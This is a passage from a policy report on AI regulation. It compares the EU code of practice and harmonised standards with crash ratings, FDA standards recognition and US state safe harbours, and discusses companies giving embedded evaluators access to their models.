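Two signatories gave outsiders more access than the code clearly requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

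An embedded evaluator can see things that an outside test misses. If a company runs a biology test ten times and reports the mildest result, an outsider who receives only the report will not know about the other nine, but someone with access to the logs and staff might. Embedded evaluators can also examine models that the company uses only internally.

These arrangements show that companies will sometimes exceed a written minimum when following it gives them no presumption of conformity, but they don't show that a presumption would have stopped them from doing so. The summer's incidents had damaged both companies' reputations, and the Commission had asked about evaluators' access in August, before either announcement. Evaluators were also campaigning for it, and both companies face political pressure in the United States. With two companies and so many possible causes, nobody can say how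 much the code contributed.

The arrangements may still affect what the code requires. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an AI Office workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The Office has asked experts what access embedded evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a company may redact or delay their reports. If the Office concludes that embedded evaluation is the state of the art for some risks, signatories with the most dangerous models will find it harder to justify doing less.

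The code's main advantage over a fixed test is that one company's better practice can become the expectation for its competitors. But a company that expects every voluntary experiment to become a duty may avoid experimenting, or may keep its experiments secret.

### Should the code become a harmonised standard?

A provider that follows the code can't be sure its elicitation was good enough until the AI Office says so. A standard could specify, for example, how many attempts to make, which tools to give the model and how skilled the testers must be. Stern's findings on medical devices suggest that such clarity matters.

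The code itself sometimes needs explaining. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in October 2026, explains how to interpret a single commitment, about who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Large companies have lawyers who can work through such documents, and they can afford to argue about what counts as the state of the art. A smaller firm whose model crosses the training threshold might prefer a list of tests, if it could afford to run them.

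A standard would also set a firmer minimum. An authority can easily show that a company made three attempts when the standard required ten, but showing that the company misjudged the skill of likely attackers is much harder.

A standard for general-purpose models would probably take years. If one were requested today and moved at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission would cite it in about May 2030. The code's drafters took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, although they missed the Act's deadline of May 2025. The drafting experts wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance to the code as the technology developed, which is much faster than amending a standard and citing it again.

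Some of the best tests are also unsuitable for a document that anyone can obtain. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a virus might itself help people make one.

The strongest objection to a presumption of conformity is that it would shift the burden of proof. At present the company has to persuade the AI Office that its testing was adequate. If the company followed a cited standard, the Office would have to show that the testing was inadequate. The company has the model, the logs and the people who ran the tests, while the Office has a few dozen evaluators. The Office's power to obtain access to models would help, but using it takes time and expertise.

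A standard could also save the Office work by letting officials check routine matters quickly and spend more time on difficult ones. That is a good reason to standardise the parts of evaluation that change slowly, such as how to record attempts, report uncertainty and give evaluators secure access. Annex ZA could then limit the presumption to those parts and leave the code to cover the choice of dangerous-capability tests and the judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

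Even this compromise is legally risky. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", and don't make clear what happens if the standard covers only some of the duties. On a strict reading, a narrow standard on record-keeping could end providers' right to rely on any of the code, including its rules on elicitation and outside evaluators. Legislators or the Commission would need to settle this question before requesting such a standard.

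## How do schemes that reward testing above the minimum work?

Some schemes give companies a reason to do better than a legal minimum. The best evidence on them comes from car crash ratings. Carmakers made their cars safer when the tests became harder, but some strengthened only the side of the car that the tests covered. US medical device regulation and US state laws on AI offer other rewards, but there is little evidence on how either affects testing.

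| Scheme | Who sets the test | What passing earns | When the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | European standards bodies, subject to the Commission's check | Authorities must presume that the product meets the law | When the Commission cites a new edition |
| Crash ratings | An independent organisation or an insurers' institute | A good rating to show to buyers | Every three years in Europe |
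| US recognition of device standards | Standards bodies, subject to the regulator's decision | A simpler application for approval | When the regulator updates its list |
| US state safe harbours for AI | A standards body, a government agency or a private verifier | A defence or presumption in court | Often with each new edition of the framework |

### Crash ratings above the legal minimum

A new car model needs legal approval before anyone can sell it in the EU. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), an independent road safety organisation, runs separate tests and awards up to five stars. Its tests go beyond the legal minimum, and it started them in 1997 despite strong opposition from carmakers, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* (2026). The ratings have no legal effect, so a poorly rated car can stay on the market, but carmakers want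 the stars because they help to sell cars.

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* allows a member organisation or a third party, as well as the carmaker, to nominate a model, so a carmaker can't avoid a bad rating simply by not volunteering.

Since 2026, Euro NCAP has scored cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Autotrade.ie's *Updated Euro NCAP protocol to target post-crash safety of EV batteries* explains that each area has a score out of 100, and a car must reach a minimum in each to earn a given number of stars. A similar rating for hiring software might cover accuracy, robustness and bias. If the top rating required at least 60 in each, a product that scored 95, 90 and 40 would not earn it, despite averaging 75.

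The 2026 rules are the largest revision since 2009, and Euro NCAP (2025) plans to update its protocols every three years. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives 2029 and 2032 as the next dates. Carmakers therefore know years in advance that the performance that earns a top score today won't earn one for later models.

The ratings can also measure how well a legally required feature works. Since 2022, EU law has required new types of car to have speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit. Euro NCAP now checks on real roads whether these systems show the correct limit, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group. A rating for AI systems could likewise measure the performance that EN 18286 leaves to providers.

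### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, runs its own crash ratings. By 2012 nearly every car did well in its original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those well-rated cars involved only the front corner. The institute therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a barrier on the driver's side.

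Many cars did badly at first. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side at 40 mph:

| Car | Passenger-side result | Did the structure look the same on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
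| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. The Forester and CX-5 also did noticeably worse on the passenger's side, although they looked symmetrical. Their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on only one side, a difference an inspector can't see.

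Seven cars are a small sample, and the differences for the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. The steering wheel's supports also naturally strengthen the driver's side a little. But a second check suggests that the choice of test explains much of the gap. The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran the 40% test on that side, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

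The carmakers hadn't cheated, since IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly. One carmaker gave the same reason in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. The study shows that passengers missed out on much of the improvement, not that they were worse off than before 2012.

IIHS launched a passenger-side test in October 2017, 16 months after publishing the study. It made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. In 2016, one of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating. In a later round, five of seven did, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The two groups may have contained different models,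 so the comparison is rough.

Drivers seem to have benefited from the original test. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that a driver in a good-rated car was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a poor-rated car. People who buy well-rated cars may also drive more carefully, so the test may not account for the whole difference.

Companies will therefore design for a rating just as they design for a harmonised standard. The gap still lasted about five years, from 2012 to 2017. But once IIHS had found it, IIHS corrected the test in far less time than the eight and a half years that European excavator makers waited for the full presumption of conformity to return, because it owns the test and could change it without anyone else's vote.

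### How the FDA recognises standards

The FDA, the US medical device regulator, recognises existing standards rather than asking standards bodies to write new ones for its device laws. A maker can meet certain requirements by declaring that its device conforms to a recognised standard, and the FDA's *Recognition of Standards and Withdrawal* says that this can make reviews simpler and more predictable.

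The FDA can recognise all of a standard, part of it or none. According to RAPS (2020), when it recognises only part, it lists the parts it accepts and rejects and explains why. It might reject a method that is scientifically unacceptable or conflicts with another standard. It could, for example, accept the wear test in a hip implant standard but not the limit on wear. The maker could then use the test but would have to justify the result separately.

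Even after the FDA recognises a standard, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it ask at any time for the data behind a declaration that a device meets it. It can reject the declaration if the data don't support it or if the standard doesn't suit the device. For devices that need approval, an expert reviewer can do this before the product goes on sale.

The FDA can withdraw recognition of a standard if a new version replaces it or if it is "no longer appropriate for meeting a requirement". It announces changes in numbered lists, such as list 062 in *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2024).

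No published figures seem to compare the FDA's speed with the EU's. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and US law gives it 60 days to answer, though it may not always meet that deadline. In the EU, EN 18286 waited roughly four months between approval and citation, about two months longer than the FDA's limit. The EU loses far more time before approval, because it usually asks for a standard written or adapted to fit its law. This extra work is meant to resolve differences between standards and the law, such as those between ISO 14971 and the old device directive.

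This is useful mainly as an example of how a regulator can accept a standard and still examine the product. It isn't evidence of whether recognition makes device companies test more.

### Legal protection for AI companies in Texas and Colorado

Some US states have tried to reward AI companies with a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Texas has had one since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires courts to presume that a company used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. The company doesn't have to follow any standard to get this presumption.

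Texas also gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A company that finds the violation through an internal review gets the defence only if it substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Texas defence rewards a company for finding a problem, rather than for meeting a standard as the EU's presumption does. This is a good idea because a company has less reason to avoid a difficult test if a bad result can protect it. But the defence is little use to a company that doesn't expect to be liable, and most of the Texas bans on private companies cover only intentional conduct.

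Suppose the firm that sells hiring software discovers that its product rejects older applicants unusually often. In Texas, an unequal effect alone doesn't prove an intent to discriminate, so the firm may not have broken the law and may not need a defence. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. So the firm has little legal reason to pay for the test.

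Colorado's original AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), went further by requiring a company to find a violation, correct it and otherwise comply with NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty, so following that standard could help a company under Colorado's law but not under the AI Act.

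Colorado replaced that law in May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the defence, the duty of care and the requirement for a risk management programme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it focuses on transparency and consumer rights and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. There is no useful record of how the original defence affected testing.

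### California's disappearing shield

California considered a much stronger reward. The first version of Senate Bill 813, in March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, nobody could have won compensation unless the harm was intentional.

Supporters, including a group of AI academics and civil society experts, argued that independent experts could update safety requirements faster than a government agency. The sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. It wanted certified companies to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

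The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the case against the bill. Once certified, a company would have little financial reason to look for new risks. Certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. The bill would also have protected a company that bought a certified driving system, noticed that it was dangerous and used it anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care.

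The earlier example of the saw showed that the critics were right about a complete shield, although some protection can encourage careless companies to test more. The bill's author then agreed to replace the shield with a presumption of due care that a victim could rebut with evidence.

By July 2026 the bill had also replaced the presumption with two levels of standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum standard for meeting state law and an advanced one for products that substantially exceed it, both to be reviewed at least once a year. Of these proposals, this came closest to a crash rating. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a commission of seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for so many industries, and legislators later dropped the two levels.

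The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The English judges treated DePuy's compliance with standards in a similar way. The audits cover a company's internal controls and processes so, like EN 18286, they may reveal little about how well the product works. Verifiers can't accept fees that depend on the result, though a company could still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency.

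California has until January 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law will create a register of auditors by January 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared a separate Californian system of standards. Nobody will be able to tell for years whether the laws improve testing.

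Other states are still considering the idea. Virginia ordered a feasibility study in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* proposes a licence for verifiers.

### Which of these features does the AI Act permit?

The AI Act already leaves room for much of what these schemes do differently:

| Feature | Example | Does the AI Act permit it? |
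|---|---|---|
| Graded results | Euro NCAP's stars | Yes, but a higher grade earns no extra legal benefit |
| Scheduled revision | Euro NCAP's three-year cycle | Yes, but the Act sets no such cycle |
| Unpublished or varied tests | IIHS crashing the untested side | Yes, when authorities investigate a product |
| Partial recognition | The FDA accepting some parts of a standard | Yes, through Annex ZA and restricted citations |
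| Power to ask for more evidence | The FDA requesting a maker's data | Yes, but for most listed uses only after sale |

Graded results would need the least legal change. Providers must already declare their systems' accuracy, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. An independent body could use a common test to publish ratings. Ratings would probably work better for AI products whose buyers bear the risk, such as the saw with a hand detector. Car buyers care about crash ratings partly because they will ride in the car. An employer that buys hiring software doesn't suffer when it wrongly rejects someone, so the employer may care more about price.

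When the Commission requests a standard, it could ask for a shorter review cycle than the usual five years. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so an update counts immediately. The EU's approach is slower, but officials check each new edition before it gives a presumption of conformity.

A cited standard can't easily contain a secret test, but authorities can vary their own tests. If a standard specified testing the saw's detector with bare hands in bright light, an inspector with reason to suspect a risk could test it with gloves in a dim workshop. A provider that expected such checks would have a reason to test more widely, much as carmakers now have a reason to strengthen both sides of the car.

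The power to ask for more evidence depends heavily on timing. Article 21 of the Act requires providers to give authorities the documents that demonstrate conformity when the authorities make a reasoned request. An FDA reviewer can raise a doubt while the maker is still waiting for approval and wants to settle it quickly, but most listed AI systems need no such approval.
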